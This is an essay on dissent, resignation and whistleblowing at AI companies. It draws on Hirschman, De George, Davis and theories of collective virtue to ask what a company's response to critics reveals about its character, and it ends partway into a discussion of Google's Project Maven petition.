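# Internal dissent and whistleblowing as tests of an AI company's character

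## Dissent, resignation and whistleblowing: the basic ideas

Internal dissent is criticism of an organisation by the people who work for it. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of its wrongful or dangerous conduct to someone who can act. At companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), both tend to begin with a choice like the one facing an engineer who, after a month of testing, concludes that a new model is unsafe. The release is nine days away. She can say nothing, object to her manager, or go over the manager's head to the board. She can resign, with or without saying why. Or she can take what she knows to a regulator, a journalist or the public. Whatever she does, outsiders who hear of it will probably treat the company's response as evidence of its character.

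### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary for such choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book on declining firms, organisations and states divided the responses of unhappy customers and members into exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation by speaking up instead of leaving. Economists had thought mostly about exit, which usually takes little effort. Voice takes more time and effort, and people are tempted to leave it to others because a policy won by one person's complaint also benefits colleagues who kept quiet. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay looking back on the book of the same name, Hirschman (1980) remarked that people who seem apathetic are often considerably interested but expect somebody else to make the effort. Ten of the engineer's colleagues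 may therefore share her doubts without telling her.

Exit and voice also interfere with each other. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and their complaints would have been the most effective. By this argument, private schools reduced the pressure on bad public schools to improve by drawing away the parents who would have pushed hardest for reform. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, Hirschman suggested that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may like to keep some exits open for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". A company may therefore offer a critic generous severance to remove a source of complaint rather than out of kindness.

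Loyalty slows this drain. A member who is attached to the organisation puts off leaving in the hope that she or somebody else can still put things right, which gives her a reason to speak up. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense has little to do with obedience, and a loyal member may complain more than anyone else. Managers have more reason to listen to her if she might really leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to the literature that Hirschman started, predicts that leaders will respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when they cannot leave at all, because people with few ways out have reason to organise. Leaders are less likely to respond when leaving is possible but difficult. An AI researcher who has offers from rival companies, but would forfeit a large block of shares by accepting one, is perhaps in that position.

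Hirschman's later essay gives two reasons to expect voice more than exit in a dispute about safety. The first is the public interest. Customers drift away if a firm's food begins to taste worse, but they protest if it becomes a health hazard, and some find the protest rewarding in itself. The second is the producer's ignorance. Hirschman's example was day care for small children, which people wanted before anyone knew quite how to provide it well. A producer in that situation needs information, and a complaint provides far more of it than a silent departure, which shows at most that somebody was unhappy. If dissatisfied customers circulate among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none of them notices a problem. Safety researchers who move quietly from one AI company to another could produce the same effect.

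A resignation with a published explanation combines exit and voice. The employee gives up whatever influence she had inside the company for more freedom to speak outside it, and how much more depends on the agreements she has signed.

### What counts as whistleblowing, and what can silence it

Employees express internal dissent to colleagues, managers or the board, for example through a memo, a petition or a question at a staff meeting. Scholars define whistleblowing in different ways, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists five elements that are usually present: the person is an insider, the information they disclose is non-public, it concerns illegal or immoral activity, they avoid the firm's usual chain of command, and they intend to solve the problem. Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, met all five when he reported the firm's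 deception about its products to a state regulator.

AI cases need a slightly wider definition of whistleblowing, because the conduct may be dangerous without being illegal and the person who speaks has often left. Whistleblowing here means that a current or former member of an organization tells someone able to act on it about conduct she believes is wrongful or dangerous. An open letter that contains only opinions does not qualify, since it discloses nothing. A report to the board is a borderline case between whistleblowing and internal dissent. Disclosure to the public raises the most ethical questions, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), and people tend to call the whistleblower either a traitor or a hero.

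Retaliation is a penalty that an employer imposes because someone spoke up, such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of pay or shares. Most disputes are about the employer's motive. A company that dismisses a critic can nearly always give another reason, and sometimes that reason is the real one. A chilling effect occurs when people who haven't been punished stay silent because they fear they would be punished for speaking up. It is much harder to document than retaliation, since the evidence consists of things that people did not say.

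Contracts can chill speech too. *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) attributes the chilling effect in the AI industry to both non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid different things. A non-disclosure (or confidentiality) agreement forbids disclosing the company's private information, even if it reflects well on the company. It would stop the engineer from saying, "The model we are releasing next week passed every safety test at the first attempt." A non-disparagement clause forbids criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true and uses only public information. It would stop her from saying, "Going by what the company has published, I think it tests its models too little."

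Confidentiality protects a company's technical secrets from rivals, but it is harder to find a purpose for a ban on criticism other than avoiding criticism. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from thirteen current and former AI employees in June 2024, makes a similar distinction. It asks companies to give up all agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, but accepts that trade secrets deserve protection and that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

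### When may an employee go public, and when must she?

Many business ethicists assume that whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firm a duty of loyalty. Loyalty here means an obligation, whereas Hirschman meant an attachment. Others argue that exchanging labour for money is too limited a relationship to create such a duty. If they are right, the engineer needs no special justification for speaking out, though she may still have promised to keep certain things confidential.

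The philosopher Richard De George gave what became the standard answer: the duty to prevent harm can outweigh the duty of loyalty if the harm is great enough. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces an early wording. Engineers are permitted to go public about the safety of a product if

1. the harm that the product will do is serious and considerable;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
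3. having got no satisfaction there, they have exhausted the channels within the company, including the board.

For an obligation to go public, De George required two further things:

4. the engineer has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

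The extra conditions reflect what tends to happen to whistleblowers. Theranos's lawyers pursued Shultz and his family, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few moralists would require anyone to bear that for a warning that will probably fail. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a later version that is easier to satisfy. The employee need only use as many internal procedures as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable, and disclosure need only be likely to prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. The difference is considerable for an engineer with nine days left, because an appeal through every level of a large company could easily take longer.

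The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory did not describe real whistleblowers, and complained of "a flood" of exceptions where one would expect a few. The theory excuses people from heavy sacrifices, but whistleblowers typically make them. It also requires serious harm and a good prospect of preventing it, but plenty of whistleblowers expose wrongs that injure nobody physically, and many fail or speak after the harm has happened. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified about the space shuttle Challenger after its crew had died. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases.

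Davis instead based his account on complicity. Whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal, and their obligation comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. On his account, an employee must speak when she believes that her firm is engaged in serious wrongdoing and that her own work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. She does not have to show that speaking will succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the common objection that this account covers only current insiders. It would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, formerly of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, formerly of the US National Security Agency, though most people would call both whistleblowers.

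Now suppose the engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe at two per cent, that a catastrophe would kill a million people, and that no law forbids the release. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths, which is far worse than most of the product defects that De George's conditions were meant for. But those conditions require that the product *will* do harm, and this one probably won't. She also can't easily convince an impartial observer when the experts disagree. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers protections for staff on a project to build artificial general intelligence, finds the same difficulty in American law. The relevant test there is a "substantial and specific danger", and the nature and timing of AI risks may be too hard to determine in advance for anyone to prove one. Read strictly, De George's conditions never oblige the engineer to warn anyone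 about the largest dangers, and they may not even permit it.

Davis's account does not require the engineer to make the forecast, but it does require serious wrongdoing, which is in dispute here. Executives who lawfully release a model, honestly believing that its benefits justify a small risk, may be mistaken without being wrongdoers. Or perhaps imposing a two per cent risk of mass death on strangers is a serious wrong whatever one believes, as the engineer may well think. The duty also seems easy to escape. If it arises from her own contribution, she can apparently end it by resigning silently, which warns nobody. Once she has resigned, the account no longer covers her. Nor would it cover most of the people who signed the 2024 letter by name, since six of the seven are listed only as former employees.

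*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* mentions one proposal that would widen the legal test to include a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. As a moral test, this looks better suited to the two per cent case because it depends on what a sensible person could know in time. However, reasonable people would sometimes raise the alarm over releases that turn out to be harmless, and their companies would suffer as a result.

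### Why insiders matter so much in AI

Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they cannot see unreleased models, results the company did not publish, or the internal argument over whether to go ahead. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, for corporate wrongdoing in general, whistleblowing has proved particularly effective where insiders know much more than outsiders. With AI, outsiders also face systems that are hard to interpret and extensive trade secrecy. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, weak obligations to share what they knew about risks with governments, and no obligation to share it with civil society. That left current and former employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The signatories were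 campaigning for more freedom for people like themselves, but their central claim, that the companies held a good deal of risk information that nobody outside could see, is hard to dispute.

Their other complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. The whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn thought this too pessimistic. In about 45 American states, including California, public policy exceptions can protect an employee who raises concerns about lawful conduct, and Kohn told a reporter that they should cover a valid concern about a catastrophic impact. That may not reassure the engineer much, since she would probably find out whether a court agreed only after losing her job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that existing protections are also generally weaker for private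 employees than for public ones, and that private companies build most foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run.

AI companies give their researchers much of their pay as shares or share-like units, which employees earn in instalments over several years. The part an employee has already earned is her vested equity. If the company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, she may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale, which gives it power over her savings long after she has left. The 2024 letter therefore called on companies not to punish criticism about risks "by hindering any vested economic benefit". Hirschman at first treated loyalty as the only thing that made exit difficult, but later conceded that exit can be expensive even without loyalty. His example was a firm that has paid to train a supplier and would have to pay again to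 train a new one. Shares that an employee has yet to earn similarly make it expensive for her to leave. Shares can also influence her without any threat, because a person whose savings depend on the company's valuation has a reason to hope that her worries are mistaken.

Under these conditions the public record is hard to interpret. A company may have no visible critics because its staff are contented or because they are afraid. If its employees complain more loudly than a rival's, the company may be more reckless, or it may only be a safer place to complain. If it dismisses a critic for disclosing private information, it may be punishing dissent, or it may be enforcing a rule that it would also have enforced against a supporter. Philosophers who write about collective virtue disagree on whether a company, as distinct from the people in it, can be good at hearing criticism at all. But suppose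 the engineer does object, and the company postpones the release, overrules her with reasons, or finds a pretext to get rid of her. What does its response show about the company?

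## Can a company have a virtue of hearing criticism?

The company's response to the engineer is evidence about its character only if a company can have lasting traits. Otherwise, it shows only how a few managers behaved in one week. People do talk as if groups have such traits, calling a jury fair-minded or a research team tenacious. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, a critic could condemn its operator for being a negligent company, as well as for any negligent act that day. De Rooij observes in *Group Character* (2022) that we judge people in the same way, blaming a liar for each lie and also for being a liar.

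A collective virtue is a good trait that belongs to an organised group itself. Even philosophers who believe in such virtues disagree about what they consist of.

### The church committee

According to the summative account, a group has a trait only if enough of its members have it. One would then learn whether a company is open to criticism by interviewing the staff and counting the open-minded ones.

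Counting a group's open-minded members can give the wrong answer about whether the group is open-minded. In *Collective Epistemic Virtues*, Reza Lahroodi imagined a church committee whose members are each open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they meet as a committee, perhaps because each wants the others to think he follows the church's line, or because they fear powerful people outside the room. The same could easily happen to the engineer. Eight managers might each privately think she has a point and still turn her down in eleven minutes because each supposes the other seven want to launch.

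In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Miranda Fricker (2009) doubts that the committee example refutes the summative account. A defender of that account can say that every member became closed-minded during the meeting, even though this was out of character, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is just the sum of theirs. Fricker therefore looks for a trait that people have only as members of the group.

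### Joint commitment

Her argument starts from three ways of describing any group that has rules and procedures: as a number of individuals, as a collective, and as a structure. Someone who says "the jury was fair-minded" may mean that enough of the jurors were, or that the jurors taken together were. Someone who says "the jury is a just system" is describing the rules, whoever is serving. A company likewise consists of its staff, the body they form, and an arrangement of policies, contracts and reporting lines.

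Fricker borrows the term "practical identity" from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to show that a group can differ from the individuals in it. A practical identity is a role, such as parent, professional or committee member, that gives a person commitments, and the commitments of one role can conflict with those of another. For example, an amateur dramatics society might fill the town hall and every nearby parking space on Thursday evenings. The members of its committee might not mind, as local residents, if the society closed, even though they work wholeheartedly for its survival when they act as a committee. The committee's devotion therefore can't be inferred by adding up how its members feel as residents.

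A sceptic may answer that a commitment I have only as a committee member is still mine, so the devotion does come from individuals. That seems right, and it limits what the example proves. But Fricker's argument still helps with the case of the engineer, because it implies that her managers' private sympathy matters little compared with how they act as managers.

Not every trait that appears only at the level of the group is a virtue. Fricker imagines a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but whose prejudices cancel out, so that the debate as a whole is neutral. A jury could reach a fair verdict in the same way. She denies that such a jury is fair-minded, because virtue requires good conduct to come from a good motive or skill, and here it comes from luck. The jury has at most a "shadow" version of the virtue and deserves no credit for it. An AI company whose reckless and timid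 executives happen to balance one another would be in the same position.

Fricker bases her positive account on Margaret Gilbert's notion of joint commitment. People make a joint commitment when each openly shows willingness to do something with the others as a body, and all of them know this. Two people who agree to go for a walk together have made one. If one of them suddenly jumps on a passing bus, the other is entitled to an explanation, and perhaps to complain. Suppose the members of a research team jointly commit to thoroughness and agree to repeat their experiments once more to be sure. If they do this because thoroughness is good, and reliably achieve it over a suitable span of time and circumstances, then the team itself is thorough. Fricker thinks this requires only that individuals pool their wills, not that the group has a ghostly mind of its own.

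Some virtues depend less on motive. Four soldiers on night watch may each face a different direction only because the army trained them to. If the watch reliably spots the enemy, it is vigilant, whatever the soldiers care about. Fricker suggests that kindness and generosity depend mainly on motive, whereas vigilance, honesty and justice depend mainly on performance. A company that listens to its engineers only because its lawyers fear a lawsuit has the wrong motive, which matters if hearing criticism is like kindness. If it is a skill like vigilance, the fear of a lawsuit may be enough, at least while the fear lasts.

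Members must know what they have committed themselves to, but they need not think of it as virtuous or know that they are good at it. A company can therefore be open to criticism without ever describing itself as open. If it does describe itself that way in its published values, that is at most evidence that it has made the commitment, not that it reliably keeps it.

### Passengers, stowaways and an institution's ethos

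A joint commitment seems to require everyone to take part, which would make collective virtue very rare. Fricker answers that people can take part in different ways. Suppose several members of an appointments committee agree to promote equal opportunities because they think recent efforts have been poor. When the full committee meets, the other members, whom Fricker calls passengers, go along with the plan, though they don't care much about it and wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The whole committee has the virtue if it reliably achieves its end, although the members who led deserve more credit. There might even be a committee made up entirely of passengers, who follow their institution's excellent procedures in the right spirit while grumbling about directives from above. Fricker thinks "it would be churlish to withhold the title of virtue" from them.

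Stowaways belong to the committee on paper but do not even go along with its commitment. Fricker accepts that, strictly speaking, a committee with a stowaway lacks the virtue, and only the members who joined in have it. This is tolerable for a committee of six, but a company with several thousand employees will always include somebody who thinks critics are a nuisance. A rule that lets one such person deprive the whole company of the virtue is too strict to be useful. It would be more sensible to ask whether the people who deal with criticism, such as senior managers, lawyers and the personnel department, share the commitment.

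Stowaways, the members who belong to a group without sharing its commitment, look much better when the group has a vice. In a police canteen where most officers tell racist jokes or laugh at them, an officer who refuses to join in has no share of the collective blame, and she may suffer a good deal for refusing. A dissenter at a company that suppresses dissent is in the same position. The members' right to rebuke one another helps to sustain bad commitments as well as good ones. Colleagues who have committed themselves to a launch date may well feel that an engineer who objects is benefiting from the group without doing her part.

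Fricker thinks that rules alone do not make an institution virtuous or vicious. A procedure has no will, so it deserves neither praise nor blame, even though people might call a child protection service negligent if it had no procedure for passing on cases when a social worker fell ill. She compares procedures to a skeleton and the people who carry them out to flesh. Clear rules for making complaints are still very important because they encourage people to behave well, but a whistleblowing policy that nobody uses would not make a company virtuous.

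In later work Fricker called the collective counterpart of an individual's character an "ethos". The 2021 chapter *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* describes an ethos as a set of shared motives and attitudes that lasts over time and would have survived somewhat different circumstances. In an ethos of justice, for example, people value fairness, express this in procedures such as trial by jury, and reach fair results. Commitment also has a looser meaning here, which includes going along with an institution's ways out of calculation, social pressure or a wish for promotion. This makes it easier to see how a large company could have an ethos.

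An ethos can fail in motive or in performance. The chapter compares two government departments that both publish inaccurate information about their own work, one because its computer systems are out of date and its staff have no clear guidelines, the other because a new government wants to hide embarrassing facts. The engineer's memo could likewise go unanswered because two departments each left it to the other, or because a vice-president suppressed it. She would hear nothing in either case, and neither she nor anyone outside the company could easily tell whether the failure was one of motive or performance.

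### Traits without a shared commitment

The main rival theory does not rely on joint commitment. *A Theory of Collective Virtue* (Baddorf and McKay, 2024) covers only organised groups that can survive the loss of some members, such as British Petroleum or the French government, which excludes two people walking to a shop. On this theory, such a group has a virtue if it has a reasonably broad and stable disposition that imitates an individual's virtue in both function and content.

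A disposition is stable if it tends to last, and broad if it operates across a suitable range of situations. A company that welcomes criticism of its office catering but not of its products has only a very narrow disposition to hear criticism. A company imitates a virtue in function if it does what a person with that virtue does. An open-minded person looks for objections, weighs them, and changes course if they are good, so an open-minded company would need people and procedures that together do the same.

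To imitate a virtue in content, a company has to respond to what the virtue concerns. Courage is an attitude towards danger, so somebody who walks past a lion without noticing it has not been brave. Baddorf and McKay doubt that companies have minds, and therefore that they have beliefs or desires. But a government's official position on immigration can have the same content as a person's belief about immigration. So the company's response has to be about the criticism. If its releases are always late because the chips arrive late, its critics gain time to make their case, but the delays are not a response to the criticism.

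Their theory can explain a vice that no member shares. In an example from Kendy Hess, the company ACME employs people who all care about the environment. One employee asks three departments for proposals for a new production line, and another picks one and trims its cost. Others adjust it to improve materials handling, efficiency and worker safety, or to use chemicals available nationally, and the last one cuts the cost again. Each change is reasonable, but the finished line pollutes a river. Baddorf and McKay conclude that ACME was careless, though no employee was, because its way of making decisions took no account of the river. A slightly different choice might have prevented the pollution, but ACME would still have been careless, just as a driver can be careless and still get home safely. A release decision could go wrong in the same way if six teams each passed on a slightly milder version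 of the engineer's warning.

Baddorf and McKay reverse the example to object to joint commitment. Suppose that nobody at ACME cares about the environment, but everyone carefully follows a policy of checking for environmental problems and correcting them. They think this company is environmentally virtuous, even though its employees never committed themselves to being so. They make a similar point about Fricker's jury. If a legal system reliably chose jurors whose biases would cancel out, the fair verdict would no longer be luck, and they would attribute it to a collective virtue. They are unsure whether the virtue would belong to the jury or to the legal system that selected it.

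The two sides may be closer than this suggests, because Fricker allows a committee made up entirely of passengers, and the staff of the reversed ACME look rather like passengers. They disagree about how little a person can do and still count as going along with a good end. Fricker requires something of the right spirit, while Baddorf and McKay accept careful compliance as long as the resulting disposition is broad and stable.

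A company's managers might find critics tiresome but obey a rule that every written safety objection from an employee must get a written answer within ten days. The rule doesn't cover objections from contractors, or those that employees raise in conversation. If the managers ignore such an objection, the company had only a narrow disposition to answer certain documents, and would have little virtue under either theory. Unforeseen cases are probably common in a young industry, so an AI company whose staff care about nothing beyond the rule may struggle to have a broad disposition. Baddorf and McKay's theory permits virtue without good motives, but such virtue may be hard to achieve in practice.

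### What the sceptics say

Sean Cordell thinks that so-called collective virtues are just desirable features of a group's structure. Baddorf and McKay present his objection as a dilemma. If virtue requires advanced mental capacities, including an ability to reflect on why the virtue is worth having, it is hard to see how a company could qualify. If it doesn't, a company's "virtue" may have too little in common with a person's to deserve the name, just as sharpness is desirable in a knife but isn't a virtue of character.

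Baddorf and McKay dispute both points. A company may fall short of being a person and still be much closer to a person than to a knife, since it has goals and policies and responds to reasons in ways that resemble belief and desire. It might also reflect through its members. If the directors spend an afternoon discussing why the firm should listen to its critics, and change its procedures as a result, their reflection could count as the company's own. Baddorf and McKay add that we admire and despise organisations, and that an employee who discovers that her company is vicious feels a horror she wouldn't feel about a merely harmful system. This describes people's reactions well, though those reactions might rest on a mistake.

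A better reason to keep the idea is that it helps explain institutional failures. Fricker (2023), in *Diagnosing Institutionalized 'Distrustworthiness'*, argues that judging institutions by their reliability alone leaves out much of the explanation of what has gone wrong when they fail. If Cordell is right, an outsider can still inspect a company's complaints procedure and call it good or bad, but she loses a reason to expect the company to act in any particular way in cases the procedure doesn't cover.

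Anita Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, accepts that institutions can be virtuous but sets a higher standard. People earn some praise for carrying out duties because, unlike institutions, they do not exist for that purpose. A court that guards against prejudice is doing its job, and if that made it virtuous, every institution that worked properly would be virtuous by definition. She concludes that an institution's virtue must be able to move it to go beyond its duty. Her example is the Fukushima fire brigade, whose bravery in facing radioactive contamination depended on individual firefighters who were willing to do more than their duty. She finds it implausible that a brave brigade could consist of cowards who are brave only when acting as its members. In her view, an institution's virtue must therefore be continuous with the virtue of its members.

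She argues that this also counts against joint commitment. Partners to a joint commitment may rebuke anyone who does not comply, but nobody deserves blame for failing to do more than duty requires. So the extra effort cannot come from a joint commitment.

She proposes instead a model of consensus that Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed in the 1970s. Suppose George and Mary have to agree on how much to give to a charity, and George starts at $100 and Mary at $0. Each splits a weight of 1 between the two of them according to how much they trust each other's judgement. George gives himself 0.6 and Mary 0.4, while Mary gives herself 0.8 and George 0.2. Each then moves to the weighted average of the two figures, so George moves to 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $0 = $60 and Mary to 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $0 = $20. Repeating the step with the same weights brings them to $44 and $28, and eventually they meet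 at about $33. Each of them now holds that figure, and so does the pair. Konzelmann Ziv thinks that the bravery of individual firefighters and the trust they place in one another over years of work combine into the bravery of the brigade in roughly this way.

In this model, if every colleague gives the engineer's opinion zero weight, they will converge on a figure that her opinion has not affected. She will converge on it too, as long as she gives their opinions any weight. A company can therefore reach complete consensus by ignoring its critic, which suggests that agreement is the wrong thing to look for here, even if the model fits a fire brigade well.

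Her demand that virtue go beyond duty is less of an obstacle. *Collective Virtue*, a paper that defends a theory based on dispositions, rejects her argument about duty, but hearing criticism can probably meet her demand anyway. People don't found AI companies to listen to complaints, and the law seldom requires a company to postpone a lawful release because an engineer is worried. The demand for continuity is harder to set aside, because a particular person has to read the memo, understand it, and take the trouble to pass it to senior managers.

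Organisations may not have stable traits at all. Situationists in psychology and philosophy argue that people's behaviour depends much more on small features of their situation than on their character, and de Rooij extends the argument to groups. An AI company's situation changes quickly. Within a year it may double its staff, take on a large investor or fall behind a rival, and its treatment of critics may change each time.

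Defenders reply that institutions are, if anything, steadier than people. The philosopher Peter French suggested that corporations would probably behave ethically more dependably than human beings because of how they are constituted. Baddorf and McKay point out that nearly everyone in the debate about individuals now accepts that human traits are less consistent than we tend to suppose, so it would be unfair to expect perfect consistency from a company. *Collective Virtue* adds that virtues come in degrees, so a company may be open to criticism to some extent. A trait can also survive a change of staff. If a cautious research team replaces a member and stays cautious, the team's caution explains its modest claims better than a list of its members does.

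The same paper warns against inferring character directly from a record. A fragile glass is still fragile even if a magician casts a spell to protect it every time it falls, so that it never breaks. Similarly, a company that was about to sell shares to the public, or that had a regulator on site, might treat every critic impeccably for a year and still be disposed to punish them. Its good record would be real but would mostly reflect those circumstances.

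These replies make it reasonable to speak of a company's character when its people and procedures together produce a pattern of response that outlasts particular managers. They establish less than some writers want, because they don't show that any given company has such a pattern.

### Is it one virtue or several?

Tolerating dissent might be a virtue in its own right or a sign of other virtues, most obviously open-mindedness. An open-minded company would want to know whether the engineer is right. An honest one would admit it if she is, and a courageous one could act on what she said even when doing so is expensive.

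Fricker defines testimonial justice as correcting for prejudice when judging how far to believe a speaker. Police officers investigating the murder of the Black teenager Stephen Lawrence in London in 1993 failed to follow up what his friend Duwayne Brooks told them, although Brooks was the chief witness and a victim of the same attack. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* applies the idea to complaints panels and argues that if a panel lacks this virtue, some groups cannot contest wrongs done to them. A reviewer at an AI company who discounts a report because its author is junior, speaks with an accent, or is known for worrying makes the same kind of mistake.

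A company can have some of these virtues without the others. If it is open-minded but cowardly, its executives may agree with the engineer and release the model anyway. Tolerance alone is weak evidence that a company hears criticism, because an indifferent company may also let staff write whatever they like on an internal forum that nobody in charge reads. There is some reason to treat hearing criticism as a separate virtue. *Collective Virtue* argues that certain virtues, such as solidarity and the ability to regulate one's own members, exist only in groups because they concern how a group's members treat one another. An individual can listen to her critics, but she has no members who might resign or lose their shares for speaking. Hearing such members is a separate task for an organisation, though one it could hardly do well without some honesty and courage.

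Aristotle placed each virtue between a deficiency and an excess, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. For the virtue of hearing criticism, the deficiency is suppression. Its cruder forms are retaliation and intimidation. *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions* also describes quieter forms. People can make it harder to be honest, for instance by warning a colleague not to rock the boat, or they can rename a vice so that it sounds like a virtue. The chapter quotes an official review of the British Home Office's treatment of Caribbean immigrants, which found a culture that "defends, deflects and dismisses criticism". Suppression tends to grow because it silences or drives out the people who would have objected to it.

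A company can also be too receptive to criticism, though this gets much less attention. It may be so anxious to appear tolerant that it overlooks careless disclosure, as when an employee who dislikes a product posts the details of an unrepaired security flaw that anyone could exploit. It may also never stop debating. If every objection reopened every decision, the most persistent objectors would get their way, even when colleagues had better arguments. Endless debate is not safe either, since objections can delay an urgent repair as easily as a launch.

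How much a company should listen depends on the stakes and the strength of the evidence, not on finding a midpoint between these two faults. It may have to listen for a long time to a warning about mass deaths. One way to avoid both faults is to make serious disclosure routine. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (2021) argues that whistleblowing can be justified as an ordinary practice of an institution and not only as an individual's last resort. An employee who has an ordinary way to report a danger needs less courage to report it and has less excuse for publishing a security flaw.

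### Five questions

An outsider cannot observe a disposition directly, but she can ask the same questions about every case. Each question below is about something that at least one of these theories requires.

1. Was the criticism heard? It has to reach somebody with the power to act on it, and that person has to judge it on its merits and not by who made it. A reply that deals with the critic's actual reasons is good evidence of this. A reply that thanks her for her passion is not.

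2. Did it affect decisions? Hearing has to do some work. The critic need not win, because a company can listen carefully and rightly decide that she is mistaken. But there should be some evidence that would have changed its mind, and over a number of cases one would expect critics to win occasionally.

3. Was the critic safe? This includes her job and her vested equity, and also slower penalties such as dull assignments and missed promotions. Her safety matters for her own sake, and because punishing her would have a chilling effect on her colleagues.

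4. Did the company bear a cost for this? Almost any company will take advice that costs it nothing. If it gives up revenue, time or a lead over a rival, that is better evidence that it cares about the criticism, and it comes closer to the conduct beyond duty that Konzelmann Ziv requires.

5. Did the pattern last? A single good response may be the work of one good manager. Repeated good responses, under different managers and under pressure, are evidence of a trait in the company.

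Suppose the engineer sends her report to the head of research, who reads all forty pages and postpones the release by six weeks so that outside testers can check her four main findings. A rival launches first, and the company loses about $30 million in sales. The testers confirm one finding, and the company fixes the problem. The company rejects the other three findings and explains why in writing. The engineer keeps her job and her shares, and a year later she is leading a team.

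Eighteen months later, the head of research has left. A second engineer raises a similar worry about a more profitable model. The new head thanks him and files his report, and the release goes ahead on schedule. In the spring, the engineer doesn't get a promotion he expected. The company says he missed two deadlines, which is true.

In the first engineer's case, the company does well on the first four questions. She was heard and was safe, her report changed the decision although most of it was wrong, and the company gave something up by delaying. The company does badly on at least two of them in the second engineer's case. Nobody answered his reasons, the company gave up nothing, and his report apparently made no difference. It is uncertain whether he was safe, since his missed deadlines may fully explain why he was not promoted. It would help to know whether colleagues who missed deadlines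 but raised no worries were promoted.

A supporter of the summative account might say that the company used to employ an open-minded head of research and no longer does. Fricker could say that the former head led a company of passengers, who went along with her and then with her successor. Baddorf and McKay would ask whether the disposition was ever stable enough to be the company's. The company could fairly object that two responses, one of them bad, are a very small sample, and that even a virtuous person has lapses. To tell a lapse from a lack of character, an outsider would have to learn what happened to the third and fourth people who objected, but those people may never have told anyone outside the company.

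## Google: the 2018 weapons petition and Timnit Gebru's exit in 2020

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would give up a military contract that thousands of them had opposed. In December 2020 it parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics research team, in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. A company that is consistently willing to hear criticism should have shown that willingness in both cases.

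### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse footage from the US military's fleet of about 1,100 drones. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted to help analysts interpret the images and so direct air strikes against the Islamic State more accurately. Google won an 18-month contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Executives later played it down as a $9 million deal, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

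Journalists revealed the Maven contract in March 2018. Employees then wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures in early April, according to The Washington Times (2018), and soon had more than 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Roughly one in twenty of the about 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed, and nearly a dozen resigned.

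Managers at first defended the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting. *The business of war*, by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, records a spokesman saying that most people had signed the petition before Google could explain the work, which the company called "non-offensive". But on 1 June Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

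The petitioners got about half of what they wanted. Google kept working on Maven until March 2019, and its principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. But Google did give up potential business. An extra $250 million would have been only about 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's revenue that year, but in October Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than it seems.

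Greene's explanation suggests little open-mindedness. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reports that she told staff Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. That reason would have applied equally if the employees had been wrong about drones. The principles are better evidence of open-mindedness because they addressed the petition's argument and bound Google in cases that nobody had yet protested.

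### What happened to the organisers

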